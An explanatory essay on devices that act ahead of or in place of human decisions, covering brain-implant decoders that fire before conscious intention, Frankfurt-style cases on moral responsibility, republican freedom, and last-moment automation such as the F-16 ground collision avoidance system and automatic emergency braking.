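*The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* (Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues, 2016) discusses this exchange for emergency braking, where speed matters a great deal. In a driving simulator, 18 people followed a car at 100 km/h and a distance of 20 m, and had to brake hard whenever it did. A computer could use their brain and leg-muscle signals to detect the intention to brake about 130 ms before they braked, which would shorten the stopping distance by 3.66 m. A later study with 20 people in a real car on a test track confirmed that the signals could reveal the intention early. This prediction is easier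 than the one in the duel because the brake lights ahead also produce a response in the driver's brain.

Drivers may still decide at the last instant to swerve. Blankertz and colleagues conclude from the duel that machines should not trigger critical actions from such signals, because the extra speed takes away people's chance to reconsider. Waiting until the person can no longer stop would not solve this, because that point probably varies between movements and may be impossible to detect in a single case. The researchers also mention using the prediction to tighten the seat belts, which is a better option because it doesn't get in the way if the driver swerves instead.

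### The piano that seemed to play itself

Nancy Smith enjoyed playing the piano until a car crash in 2008 left her paralysed from the neck down. Years later, in a trial at the California Institute of Technology, surgeons implanted electrodes in her posterior parietal cortex, a region towards the back of the brain that helps to plan movements. A decoder, a program that turns recorded brain activity into commands, learned to recognise which finger she was trying to move and pressed the matching key of an on-screen piano. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?* (2025) reports that she played simple melodies such as "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". But she said that sometimes "the keys just automatically hit themselves without me thinking about it", and it seemed to her that the system knew the tune.

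Aflalo, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried to explain this in *Implicit mechanisms of intention*. They first repeated Libet's experiment with Smith and another paralysed participant. A cue told the participant to shrug a shoulder or try to squeeze a hand. The participant waited for at least one turn of a clock, acted when they felt the urge, and then reported when the urge had come. As in earlier studies, brain activity rose sharply hundreds of milliseconds before the reported urge. But it had begun to change several seconds earlier, as soon as the cue appeared.

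In a second experiment, Smith decided before each cue whether to take part in that trial. She chose to in 65% of 286 trials. When she opted out, the cue produced either no movement-related activity or activity that died away quickly. The early signal therefore resulted from her conscious choice to do the task. Aflalo and colleagues could not find the choice itself in the recordings from before the cue, and they suspect that other parts of the brain encode it. Their only evidence that she had decided by then was her own report.

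The last experiment most resembled playing the piano. Smith moved her shoulder, thumb or index finger in any order, whenever she liked. Around the time she began one movement, the recordings already contained information about which would come next, even when the next was two or more seconds away. Aflalo and colleagues speculate that the same thing happened at the piano. In their account, Smith decided to play a tune, her brain prepared the sequence of keys, and the decoder played each note before she had thought about it.

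They also show why a decoder would fire too soon. It compares the current pattern of activity with a typical pattern at rest and a typical pattern during movement, and picks the nearer one. If *D*<sub>rest</sub> and *D*<sub>go</sub> are the distances to the two patterns, adjusted for how much activity normally varies, the comparison comes down to

$$\text{relative distance} = \frac{D_{\text{rest}} - D_{\text{go}}}{D_{\text{rest}} + D_{\text{go}}}$$

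The result lies between −1 and 1, and the decoder acts when it is above zero. A pattern at a distance of 3 from rest and 5 from movement gives −0.25, so the decoder does not act. After the cue, while participants were only waiting, their activity settled about halfway between its resting level and zero, so ordinary fluctuations could push it above zero. The decoder correctly identified the movement the person was planning but acted too early.

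Aflalo and colleagues then built a decoder that also took account of how activity usually develops from planning to movement. On the same recordings, it acted only at the time of the intended movement. They have not tested how such a decoder feels to use. Waiting for a conscious intention is also not always right. Skilled typists, for example, are not aware of each keystroke, so an implant that waited for that awareness would slow them down.

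Smith had begun the tune at the piano and wanted those notes, so her initiative and autonomy were largely intact, but she had no sense of agency over the individual keys. Almost the reverse happened when a muscle stimulator moved people's fingers slightly early, and they claimed taps that the machine had started as their own. It is unclear whether Smith could have stopped halfway through a line. The trials in which she opted out suggest that a decision not to play would have shown up in the signal, but in those trials she decided before the activity began.

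### Removing the intention, the movement or the effect

Smith volunteered her remark about the piano, but most users will not comment on every action of an implant. Researchers therefore also use an indirect sign of agency called intentional binding, in which people perceive a voluntary movement and the sound it causes as closer together in time than they really are. Participants judge the times by reading a clock, as Libet's participants did. Earlier experiments could not separate the intention from the movement, because in a healthy person an intention to move normally leads to a movement.

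In *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025) studied a paralysed man with electrodes in his primary motor cortex, the last area of the cortex to process commands to the muscles. When he tries to close his hand, a decoder detects the attempt and a muscle stimulator closes the hand for him. Because a computer links his intention to the movement, the experimenters could separate the two. He held a ball, and a tone sounded 300 ms after he squeezed it. In some blocks of trials, the stimulator closed his hand when he had not intended it. In others, the decoder detected his intention and the tone followed, but his hand stayed still. In a third kind of block, he squeezed the ball but no tone followed.

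| What the experimenters removed | Reported time of intention | Reported time of movement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −597 ms | −526 ms |
| The intention | (none to report) | −355 ms |
| The movement | −796 ms | (none to report) |
| The tone | No significant change | No significant change |

Times are relative to when the movement actually started, or would have started. The man judged everything to happen about half a second too early, perhaps because of his condition or his long training with the implant, so only the differences matter. The movement seemed to come 171 ms later when there was no intention, and the intention seemed to come 199 ms earlier when there was no movement. When both were present, he perceived them as only 71 ms apart. People usually perceive a movement and the tone that follows it as closer together than they are, but this effect was much weaker here. He placed the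 tone 314 ms after the movement, which is almost exactly right, and Noel and colleagues report only a partial replication of the effect.

This finding comes from one man over 12 sessions, and his sense of time may be unusual. If it holds for others, designers could use it to check whether a user experiences an implant's movement as connected to an intention. Nobody has yet applied it to an implant that acts early, as Smith's did.

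On average, activity in this man's motor cortex began to rise within about 14 ms of the moment he reported intending to move, with an uncertainty of around 120 ms either way. In Smith's parietal cortex, activity rose hundreds of milliseconds before the urge to move. The comparison is between two people studied with different methods, but it suggests that where the electrodes are placed helps determine how far ahead of its user the machine can act.

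A decoder can predict a movement correctly without the user feeling responsible for it. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (Bertoni, Noel and colleagues, 2025) analysed trials in which the same man was asked after each movement whether he had generated it. He nearly always said yes when his hand and a virtual hand on a screen both made the movement the decoder had detected, and no when both did the opposite. When the two hands disagreed, his answers varied, depending partly on the rhythm of his motor cortex about a quarter of a second before the movement.

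### An implant that detects a mistake first

The New York company Synchron makes an implant that sits in a blood vessel next to the motor cortex and lets paralysed people choose options on a screen by imagining that they move a foot. According to Scientific American, its researchers have found a signal that appears just before a user selects the wrong option and slightly before the user is aware of the mistake. The work is unpublished. Tom Oxley, the chief executive, says the company now has to decide what to do with the signal. The implant could correct the mistake automatically, which would be faster but mean acting on the user's behalf, or it could wait for the user to notice.

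The signal's error rate matters, but Synchron has given no figures. Suppose a user makes 1,000 selections, of which 40 are mistakes, and the implant catches 90% of the mistakes but also flags 5% of the correct selections. It would fix 36 mistakes and wrongly change 48 correct selections. More than half of its corrections would override what the user wanted, even though the detector sounds accurate. The implant could instead prompt the user to confirm each flagged selection, which would delay only those 84.

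Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, describes such choices as a dial between agency and speed. He wonders whether people who hand over some control will feel that the action is not theirs, or will "just begin to feel that that was what they wanted in the first place". The second possibility is more troubling, because a user who comes to accept every correction will never report a false positive. Maryam Shanechi, an engineer at the University of Southern California, is sceptical of larger claims about implants that respond to subconscious wishes, because implants can decode only what their training data covers, and such data is hard to get.

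### Veto control

One safeguard is veto control, in which the device announces an action and goes ahead unless the user stops it. This gives users back some of the time to change their minds, and it suits actions that are slow or hard to undo. With fast movements, though, waiting for a veto takes up much of the time gained by predicting them. A device that detects a movement 500 ms ahead and then waits 200 ms for an objection gains at most 300 ms. Alert people needed 200 ms when their only task was to watch for a red light, and someone who is tired or looking elsewhere would need longer. A device that detects a movement only 80 ms ahead has no time to offer a veto.

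A paralysed user may also have to veto an action through the same implant that triggered it by mistake. If the decoder mistakes planning for acting, it may also misread an attempt to stop. In principle, a device could use brain recordings to detect when someone breaks off a movement, then cancel whatever that movement had triggered.

*Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech* (Maslen and Rainey, 2020) examines implants that would turn imagined speech into sound, with a language model to fill in what the brain signals leave unclear. Maslen and Rainey argue that someone who moves an artificial arm mainly cares about reaching the goal, whereas a speaker also cares about the wording, because it is part of what they express. Yet speakers often begin with what Maslen and Rainey call hazy intentions, such as knowing that they want to disagree but finding the words as they go. A user with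 a hazy intention has no finished sentence in mind to check the device's version against, so they may let a sentence pass that they would never have put that way. This problem goes further when AI drafts replies for implant users. Maslen and Rainey therefore accept that a speech implant may have to be slower to give its user enough control over the wording. They also distinguish ownership of the words from responsibility for them, since a user may have helped to cause an insult that does not represent what they think.

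An action may also go ahead without the user having allowed it. Lavazza describes an experiment by Kühn and Brass in which people had to press a button as fast as possible, but sometimes saw a signal that let them choose whether to go on. Judging by their reaction times, some presses came too fast for any decision, yet people said they had chosen to make them. An implant user who misses the veto window could make the same mistake in good faith and accept the blame for an action they had no time to stop.

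## A thought experiment about a controller who steps in only if needed

An implant user who had no time to stop an action can offer the excuse that they could not have done otherwise. This excuse relies on the principle of alternative possibilities, which holds that a person is morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Most philosophers took the principle for granted until about 1970, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020). The principle implies that nobody is responsible for anything if determinism is true and leaves nobody able to do otherwise. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens.

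In 1969 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt attacked the principle with an imaginary controller who can tell what a person is about to decide and is ready to override the decision, but never has to.

### Black and Jones

*Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) begins with Jones, who has decided to do something for his own reasons when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If he panics, forgets his decision and acts from fear, he is not responsible for the act. If he instead acts only on his earlier decision, even though the threat would have moved him as it would any reasonable person, Frankfurt thinks he is as responsible as if nobody had threatened him. Critics can object that Jones could still have defied the threat and accepted the penalty, so Frankfurt changes the example so that Jones could not have acted otherwise.

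Black wants Jones to perform a certain action, but would rather not reveal this. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind and does nothing unless he sees that Jones is going to decide against his wishes. In that case, Black will make Jones decide and act as Black wants, perhaps by hypnosis or by manipulating his brain. Frankfurt invites readers to choose whatever method they think would leave Jones no alternative. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing.

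A later version by John Martin Fischer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, makes Black a neurosurgeon. While removing a tumour, he secretly puts a device in Jones's brain, and a computer uses it to monitor how Jones is inclined to vote. If Jones leans towards the Democrat, the computer will make him decide to vote for the Republican. Jones decides on his own to vote Republican, so the computer does not intervene.

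Frankfurt's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Jones could not have avoided voting Republican, because Black would have made him do it.
2. Black did nothing, so Jones voted for the same reasons as he would have if Black had never existed.
3. His lack of an alternative therefore played no part in why he voted as he did.
4. A fact that played no part in why a person acted cannot excuse the act.
5. So Jones is as responsible for his vote as he would have been without Black, which is to say fully responsible.
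6. A person can therefore be responsible for something they could not have avoided, and the principle is false.

The argument depends mostly on step 4. Suppose Kurt steals a colleague's lunch because he is hungry, and learns afterwards that a bully had been waiting to force him to steal it. He would be dishonest to plead that he had no choice. Frankfurt argues that we accept "I couldn't help it" as an excuse because we assume it explains what the person did. He proposes a new principle: people are not responsible for what they did if they did it *only* because they could not have done otherwise. Under this principle, the people whose fingers a muscle stimulator moved on a red light would still have an excuse, but Jones would not.

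Fischer (2012) traces the idea back to John Locke, who imagined a man carried asleep into a locked room where he finds someone he has longed to see. The man stays willingly, without knowing that he can't leave. Locke's example is less damaging to the principle because the man could have decided to leave and tried the door, whereas Black can also control the decision itself.

### How Black knows

Black needs some basis for his prediction. Frankfurt suggests in a footnote that Jones's face has always twitched when he was about to choose one option and never when he was about to choose the other. Real devices also rely on such signs, including the brain activity that precedes a movement. Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet raised the most influential objection to the case by asking whether the sign settles what Jones will do.

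Suppose that once the sign appears, Jones is bound to vote Republican. Then something had fixed his decision before he made it. In this debate, libertarians are philosophers who believe that people have free will and that determinism would rule it out. They will deny that Jones is responsible, and Frankfurt's defenders can't simply assume that he is, because the dispute is partly about whether people are responsible for decisions with such causes.

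Now suppose that the sign is right only 99 times in 100. Black sees it and doesn't intervene, but Jones can still change his mind and vote for the Democrat. He is responsible, but he also had an alternative. Either way, Frankfurt doesn't have the example he needs, a person who is clearly responsible and clearly had no alternative.

The objection is a good one against Frankfurt's refutation of the principle, but it gives much less reason to think that a controller who never steps in gives anyone an excuse. Frankfurt's critics agree that Jones is responsible if the sign leaves his choice open. If the sign settles the choice, they excuse him because of whatever caused his decision, and Black played no part in causing it.

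Fischer uses this point. He grants for the sake of argument that the sign settles the choice, and even that Jones is not responsible, but replies that Black's presence still isn't the reason he isn't. *Fischer against the Dilemma Defense* argues that the objection survives this reply. Fischer does seem to have given something up, since he no longer has an example of a responsible person without alternatives, only an argument that one way of removing alternatives doesn't itself remove responsibility. In *Ginet's Argument against Frankfurt Cases*, Loutensock complains that Ginet assumes the principle by making Jones's responsibility depend on whether he could have prevented the sign. That is a fair criticism of Ginet's version, but the objection doesn't need that condition.

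### Controllers who do not need a reliable sign

Alfred Mele and David Robb tried to design a case in which the controller doesn't have to predict a person's decision from an earlier sign. In their example, Bob is considering whether to steal a car, and nothing determines how his deliberation will end. Black, the controller, starts a separate, unconscious process in Bob's brain that will make him decide at noon to steal the car unless he makes that decision by himself at noon. Bob does decide by himself to steal it, so the process has no effect.

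Critics doubt that this arrangement is possible. If Black's process is still running at noon, it is hard to see why it doesn't also cause the decision. Mele and Robb add that the process blocks the pathways in Bob's brain that would lead to any other decision. Derk Pereboom compares this to an atom that could swerve at random but is falling through a tube that fits it exactly. The atom never touches the sides, but because it has no room to swerve, its path is no longer obviously undetermined.

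Pereboom's own example still uses a sign to trigger the intervention, but the sign is now something the person needs in order to decide differently, and it doesn't guarantee that he will. Joe is thinking of claiming an illegal tax deduction. Only a strong moral reason could change his mind, and he might still cheat if one occurred to him. Such a reason could occur to him at any moment, but nothing determines whether it will. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that will make Joe decide to cheat if it detects that such a reason has occurred to him. None does, he decides to cheat, and the device stays idle. Joe could not have decided to be honest, because he would first have had to think of the reason, and the device would then have acted. But nothing settled his decision in advance, since the reason could have occurred to him at any time.

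This seems the better reply, because it needs only a sign that must come before an honest decision, rather than a sign that guarantees a dishonest decision. Its drawback, which matters outside philosophy, is that a controller without a perfect sign can guarantee the outcome only by intervening early, and often unnecessarily. If Joe would have cheated in seven out of ten cases in which the reason occurred to him, seven out of ten interventions would be false positives.

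### Flickers of freedom

The principle's defenders can also say that Jones had at least a small alternative. He could have shown an inclination to vote for the Democrat. Or, in Margery Naylor's version, he could have failed to vote Republican *on his own*, because if Black had intervened, the vote would not have been Jones's own doing. Frankfurt grants that it is in a way up to Jones whether he acts on his own or because of Black. Fischer calls such alternatives "flickers of freedom".

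Fischer answers that a flicker is too slight to explain why Jones is responsible. If Black intervened, Jones would be having something done to him, not choosing differently. An alternative usually matters because the person could have done something better, and being controlled by Black is not something better that Jones could have done. Some defenders reply that the flicker matters because it shows that nothing determined Jones's actual choice. That may be right, but then the explanation depends, as Frankfurt wanted, more on how Jones's decision came about than on what he could have done.

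Another defence distinguishes general abilities from opportunities. A healthy driver stranded in the wilderness without a car has the general ability to drive but not the opportunity. Jones likewise keeps his general ability to vote for the Democrat while Black is idle, and that may be all the principle requires. Even some philosophers who share Frankfurt's wider aim reject his argument. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* defends the compatibility of responsibility with determinism, but argues that Frankfurt's stories should not persuade anyone who starts from the ordinary view. Philosophers have not reached a consensus.

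### Guidance control

If Jones can be responsible without having alternatives, his responsibility must have another basis, which Fischer and Mark Ravizza find in the process that actually produced his decision. They distinguish regulative control, which requires alternatives, from guidance control, which does not. In their example, Sally is driving a driving-school car with two sets of controls, and she steers it to the right. The instructor is content with this, but would have turned the car to the right if she had tried to go anywhere else. Sally therefore has guidance control of the car without regulative control.

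A person has guidance control over an action when the process that leads to it is their own and responds to reasons. Roughly, people make a process their own by coming to see themselves as the source of what it produces and as fair targets of praise or blame for it. To test whether the process responds to reasons, we keep it the same, imagine that the person had a good reason to act differently, and ask whether they would recognise the reason and act on it in at least some such situations.

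Black's two possible courses give different results.

| | Black stays idle | Black acts through the device |
|---|---|---|
| What produces the vote | Jones's deliberation | The device |
| Is the process his own? | Yes | No |
| Would it respond to a good reason to vote for the Democrat? | Yes | No |
| Could Jones have voted for the Democrat? | No | No |
| Is Jones responsible for the vote? | Yes | No |

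Jones has no alternative in either case, so the lack of one cannot explain why he is responsible in only one of them. How Black intervenes also matters. If Black threatened Jones, Jones's vote would still come from his own deliberation, in response to a very strong reason. Jones might then have guidance control and still deserve no blame, because giving in would be reasonable.

Fischer and Ravizza have to leave Black out of the imagined situations, since he would otherwise block every vote for the Democrat. They can justify this when the device only monitors Jones, because it is not part of how Jones deliberates. The justification is weaker for Mele and Robb's example, in which the other pathways in Bob's brain are blocked. Carlos Moya points out that Bob would then decide to steal the car even after learning that its alarm system kills thieves.

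In *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers*, Levy objects to ignoring the controller. Suppose a swimmer would freeze at the sight of deep water, but a device would calm her if she did. She seems able to rescue someone even when the device doesn't have to act. If the device can give her an ability without acting, Black might take one away from Jones without acting, including one that responsibility depends on. *Frankfurt-style cases User Manual* replies that cases like Jones's can be used against the principle in two ways, and that Levy's objection, even if sound, defeats only one. Levy's point does show that a controller's inaction doesn't prove he made no difference to what a person can do. But Jones's reasons, and the way he weighed them, would have been the same without Black, and those still seem to be what we judge when we praise or blame him.

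The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* notes that manipulation is a harder problem for the account. Black might have spent years shaping Jones's values so that Jones's ordinary deliberation, which responds to reasons, would favour the Republican. The requirement that the process be Jones's own is meant to deal with such cases, but philosophers disagree about whether it succeeds.

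### Outcomes and omissions

A person who is responsible for a decision may not be responsible for its result. The Republican would have had one more vote whatever Jones decided. Peter van Inwagen holds that people are responsible for a state of affairs only if they could have prevented it, so on his view Jones would not be responsible for the total. Similarly, the tenant whose landlord's heating was about to come on may be to blame for turning the dial but not for the flat being warm.

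William Rowe disagrees. In his example, you throw a switch that sends a train down a track where a dog is tied. Unknown to you, someone else would have thrown it if you hadn't. You could not have saved the dog, but Rowe says you caused its death and are responsible for it. This seems right about the dog, and it supports blaming the tenant for the waste too.

Responsibility can seem to work differently for failures to act. Bob sees a robbery and decides not to bother calling the police, unaware that every phone in the city is dead. He may be to blame for not trying to call, but hardly for not calling, since he could not have. Fischer and Ravizza once concluded that people are responsible for an omission only if they could have acted, but later withdrew the claim. One reason to doubt it is the case of an idle lifeguard who never considers saving a swimmer. If he had considered it, a hidden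 phobia would have paralysed him. He could not have attempted the rescue, yet he stayed in his chair because he was lazy, not because of the phobia.

### A power that nobody uses

Locke said that the man in the locked room stays voluntarily but is not free to leave. Frankfurt similarly grants that what Jones does "is not up to him". Holton, in *Frankfurt I*, stresses that Frankfurt is writing about moral responsibility, not freedom. Black may therefore take something from Jones even without intervening.

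In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2024) discusses social freedom, which he separates from free will. He starts from Thomas Hobbes, who held that a person is unfree only if something blocks the option they want. Isaiah Berlin saw that on this view prisoners could free themselves by learning to like prison. Berlin therefore compared options to doors and held that a person is free only if every door is open, including those they don't want to use. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper with the power to shut the doors at will.

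His view belongs to a republican tradition that goes back to ancient Rome, and its central example is the slave of a kindly master. The slave may always do as he likes, but only because the master lets him. Republicans call this domination, meaning subjection to another's uncontrolled power to interfere, and define freedom as its absence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a slave who learns to read his master's moods and so avoids interference. His life improves, but it would be odd to say he is becoming freer.

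By this standard Black dominates Jones. In Pettit's terms Black even has active control, because he would certainly stop Jones from voting for the Democrat. Black would still have standby control if he lost all interest in politics but left the device in place. Jones could then vote for either candidate, so Frankfurt's argument would no longer apply to him. Pettit would still call Jones unfree, because Jones could vote as he liked only as long as Black didn't mind.

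A power to interfere with someone does not dominate them if they control it. Pettit's example is Andrea, who gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. If Bob refuses to give her the key tonight, he is following her instructions. If Jones had asked for the device and could have it removed on a day's notice, Black would be in Bob's position. Republican theorists disagree about whether effective public rules are enough to control a power or whether the people affected must control it themselves.

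Critics reply that a power matters only if someone is likely to use it. Moen describes a "pure negative" view of freedom, on which people are free to do whatever nobody prevents them from doing. Frankfurt's Black arguably makes Jones unfree even on this view, since he would prevent a vote for the Democrat, but the Black who has lost interest does not. Another critic, Thomas Simpson, argues that a people strong enough to control its state would dominate each of its members, so nobody could ever be free in the republican sense. Lovett and Pettit reject this argument in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, and in *Domination and Subordination* Pettit (2026) defends the idea of domination against a rival account by Niko Kolodny. Pettit also accepts that domination varies with how easily and safely the other party could interfere. This makes the view more plausible, because a surgeon with a hidden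 switch is a greater threat than neighbours who would have to organise first.

### Responsible and unfree

Frankfurt's claim about responsibility and Pettit's about freedom can both be true, since Frankfurt's concerns why a person acted and Pettit's concerns who has power over their options. The table applies both claims to a vote for the Republican.

| Version of the case | Is Jones responsible for his vote? | Does anyone dominate him? |
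|---|---|---|
| Black would intervene but has no need to | Yes | Yes |
| Black could intervene but no longer cares | Yes | Yes |
| Jones asked for the device and can have it removed | Yes | No |
| A natural quirk of his brain would have produced the same vote | Yes | No |
| Black intervenes | No | Yes |

Replacing Black with natural forces shows most clearly that judgements about Jones's responsibility are independent of judgements about whether he is dominated. Frankfurt says that a machine, or natural forces with no will behind them, could replace Black without affecting Jones's responsibility. For Pettit the replacement matters because only another agent can dominate Jones, although a natural obstacle may leave him without the capacity that a free choice requires. If a machine replaced Black, whoever controls it would presumably dominate Jones.

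The views would conflict only if responsibility required freedom in Pettit's sense, and that is hard to believe. If a slave with a kindly master betrays a friend for money, the slave deserves blame, and his master's unused power doesn't excuse him. Being to blame doesn't make him any less a slave. Similarly, a record showing that Black never intervened would be good evidence that Jones is responsible for his votes, but it would not make Jones free. A sincere promise from Black to leave the device alone wouldn't make Jones free either, because Jones would still depend on Black to keep the promise.

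## Aircraft and cars that take over in the last second

Since 2014 the US Air Force has flown F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which works somewhat like Black, the controller in Frankfurt's thought experiment. The system monitors the flight and almost never acts, but it takes the controls for a few seconds if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Unlike Black, who overrides a decision, Auto GCAS usually acts when the pilot has made none. A pilot who flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground has typically lost track of which way is up, become absorbed in another task, or fainted in a tight turn. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes of this kind.

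The Air Force tried warnings first. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) explains why they failed. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react, so it often comes when nothing is wrong, and pilots learn to ignore it. A disoriented or unconscious pilot may not notice it. Extra training did not help, and experienced pilots crashed as often as others. An automatic recovery doesn't depend on a pilot's reaction time, so it can start when it is too late for a warning to help.

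### How the system finds the last moment

Griffin and colleagues describe a calculation that the aircraft repeats throughout the flight.

1. Locate: the navigation system places the aircraft on a digital map of terrain heights.
2. Scan: the software selects a fan-shaped area of the map ahead, which bends into the turn if the aircraft is turning. It divides the area into strips across the flight path and keeps the highest point in each, which gives an outline of the terrain seen from the side.
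3. Predict: it simulates an escape that starts now, in which the aircraft rolls until its wings are level and then pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity.
4. Compare: it lays the simulated escape over the outline of the terrain.
5. Recover: if the two touch anywhere, the autopilot carries out the escape and then returns control to the pilot.

The system simulates the path the aircraft would take to escape, so a pilot can fly straight at a mountain without triggering the system as long as that path would clear the mountain with room to spare.

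The system also only needs to predict that the pilot will not pull up in time. Waiting makes this prediction much more reliable, since a pilot who meant to pull up would normally have done so already. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes a student who fainted in a turn and was less than four seconds from the ground when his F-16 rolled upright and climbed. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, could not tell at first whether the system or the student had done it.

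### Why saving the pilot comes last

*Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP* (Skoog, 2009) lists the designers' three rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. Griffin and colleagues state that a higher rule overrides a lower one, so the system has to stay inactive if trying to prevent a collision might damage the aircraft or stop the pilot from carrying out the mission. The FAA VAIL Project's *gcas introduction* gives the example of a system that switches itself off when it cannot verify which way up the aircraft is, because a pull-up in the wrong direction would fly the aircraft into the ground.

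This order helps Auto GCAS save lives, because pilots can turn the system off and would do so if it kept interrupting them. The order also reflects how rarely pilots need the system. During nearly every hour of flying, it could only do harm, so even a small rate of wrong interventions could outweigh the rescues.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how the developers decided when an intervention would count as an interruption. Test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached the limit of their own comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The developers used the results to set what they call the nuisance budget, the period between when pilots would no longer consider a recovery premature and when the hardest possible recovery would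 only just clear the ground. The system has to act within this period, even though its map and predictions are imperfect.

The developers measured this margin in seconds, whereas earlier systems had used height above the ground. A height of 300 m is ample in a shallow descent but may be too little in a steep dive. *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an F-16.net account of a 1998 test flight, reports that pilots typically pulled up about 1.5 seconds before they would have hit the ground. On the same flight, the test pilot flew between hills about 60 m above the desert at over 500 knots, and the system made no unwanted recoveries.

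### How a pilot can refuse

Two arrowheads on the pilot's display warn of an automatic recovery by moving towards each other until they touch. In the 1998 aircraft, they appeared about five seconds before the recovery, which gave an alert pilot time to intervene. The pilot could pull up unaided, or cancel the recovery with a switch on the control stick or a push of 19 lb (about 85 newtons).

At first, the test team let any movement of the stick override the recovery, because pilots insisted on having the final say. They changed this after finding that overriding for 0.3 seconds in the wrong direction could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of height. Pilots could then pull up harder during a recovery but could not roll or turn. This restriction makes sense because a disoriented pilot is likely to move the stick the wrong way. It prevents accidental overrides but still lets the pilot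 refuse on purpose. The current F-16 system also has an override, according to Lockheed Martin, and *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) treats the pilot's ability to intervene as part of doing no harm.

Pilots can refuse a recovery or switch the system off, so it does not dominate them in Pettit's sense, at least if their commanders leave that choice to them. Most pilots seem to want the system. Skoog, who managed the project at NASA, says in AOPA's *automation saves another pilot* that pilots resisted the idea at first but changed their minds within weeks of its introduction.

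### Saves and nuisances

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s in 12 incidents since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an older count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. According to Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026), Israel's defence ministry has signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to fit a system of this kind to its F-16s.

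Counting saves requires judging what the pilot would have done without the system. This is easy when the pilot was unconscious, but other cases can be disputed. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) reports that the system activated in three incidents involving another fighter, the F-22. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin considers only one definite.

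Unwanted recoveries are rare. A pilot quoted by the military aviation site Fighter Sweep counted three in 1,000 hours of flying by his squadron. Early users also complained about recoveries while they were diving to fire at ground targets. The pilot says this happens mainly when someone flies the attack too slowly and too low, or too fast and too steeply. If he is right, the system in effect enforces a standard way of attacking.

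LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, consider how regulators could approve such systems for small private aircraft. They distinguish a nuisance activation, in which a working system acts too early, from an erroneous one, which results from a fault such as a mistake in the terrain map. For overall safety they use a risk ratio:

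$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\text{collisions outside its scope} + \text{failed rescues} + \text{collisions it causes}}{\text{collisions without the system}}$$

Suppose a fleet would have 100 collisions without the system. With it, 10 still happen in situations it does not cover, 5 happen because a rescue fails, and the system causes 2. The ratio of collisions with the system to collisions without it is 17/100, or 0.17, and anything below 1 is an improvement. LeClair and colleagues want a stricter limit on the collisions a system causes than on its failed rescues, although a collision of either kind adds the same amount to the ratio. This seems right, because a pilot who dies in a failed rescue was already about to crash, while a pilot whom the system flies into the ground was safe until it acted. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, grounded after two fatal crashes, as a lesson that preventing accidents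 is not enough if a safety system can also cause them.

### The same interval on the road

Automatic emergency braking applies the last-moment idea to cars. Cameras and radar detect an obstacle ahead, and the car brakes if the driver has not. Suppose a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and can slow down by 8 m/s every second. If *v* is the closing speed, *a* the braking and *t* the driver's reaction time, the distances needed to stop are

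$$d_{\text{machine}} = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{15^2}{2 \times 8} \approx 14 \text{ m}, \qquad d_{\text{driver}} = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 15 \times 1.2 + 14 \approx 32 \text{ m}$$

A driver who takes 1.2 seconds to react must therefore decide to brake by about 32 m. (The machine needs some time to react too, which the example ignores.)

| Distance left | What an undecided driver can still do | What automatic braking takes away |
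|---|---|---|
| 60 m | Spend almost two more seconds deciding | A choice between braking, changing lanes and waiting for the vehicle to move |
| 32 m | Stop just in time, by deciding now | Very little |
| Between 32 m and 14 m | Brake, but too late to avoid a crash | No choice that could still prevent the crash by braking |
| Less than 14 m | Make the crash less severe | The same, though the car now hits the vehicle anyway |

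Between 32 m and 14 m, an undecided driver's intention to brake no longer determines whether there is a crash. Their responsiveness in that respect is already zero, so the machine can't reduce it. They might still recognise an excellent reason to stop, but too late to act on it. The machine gives them an outcome they almost certainly want and can no longer bring about themselves.

At 60 m, the same braking would replace a decision the driver still has time to make. It is also more likely to be unnecessary, since the driver may have noticed that the vehicle ahead is about to pull away. A system that prevents an impaired driver from starting the car acts much earlier, before there is any obstacle.

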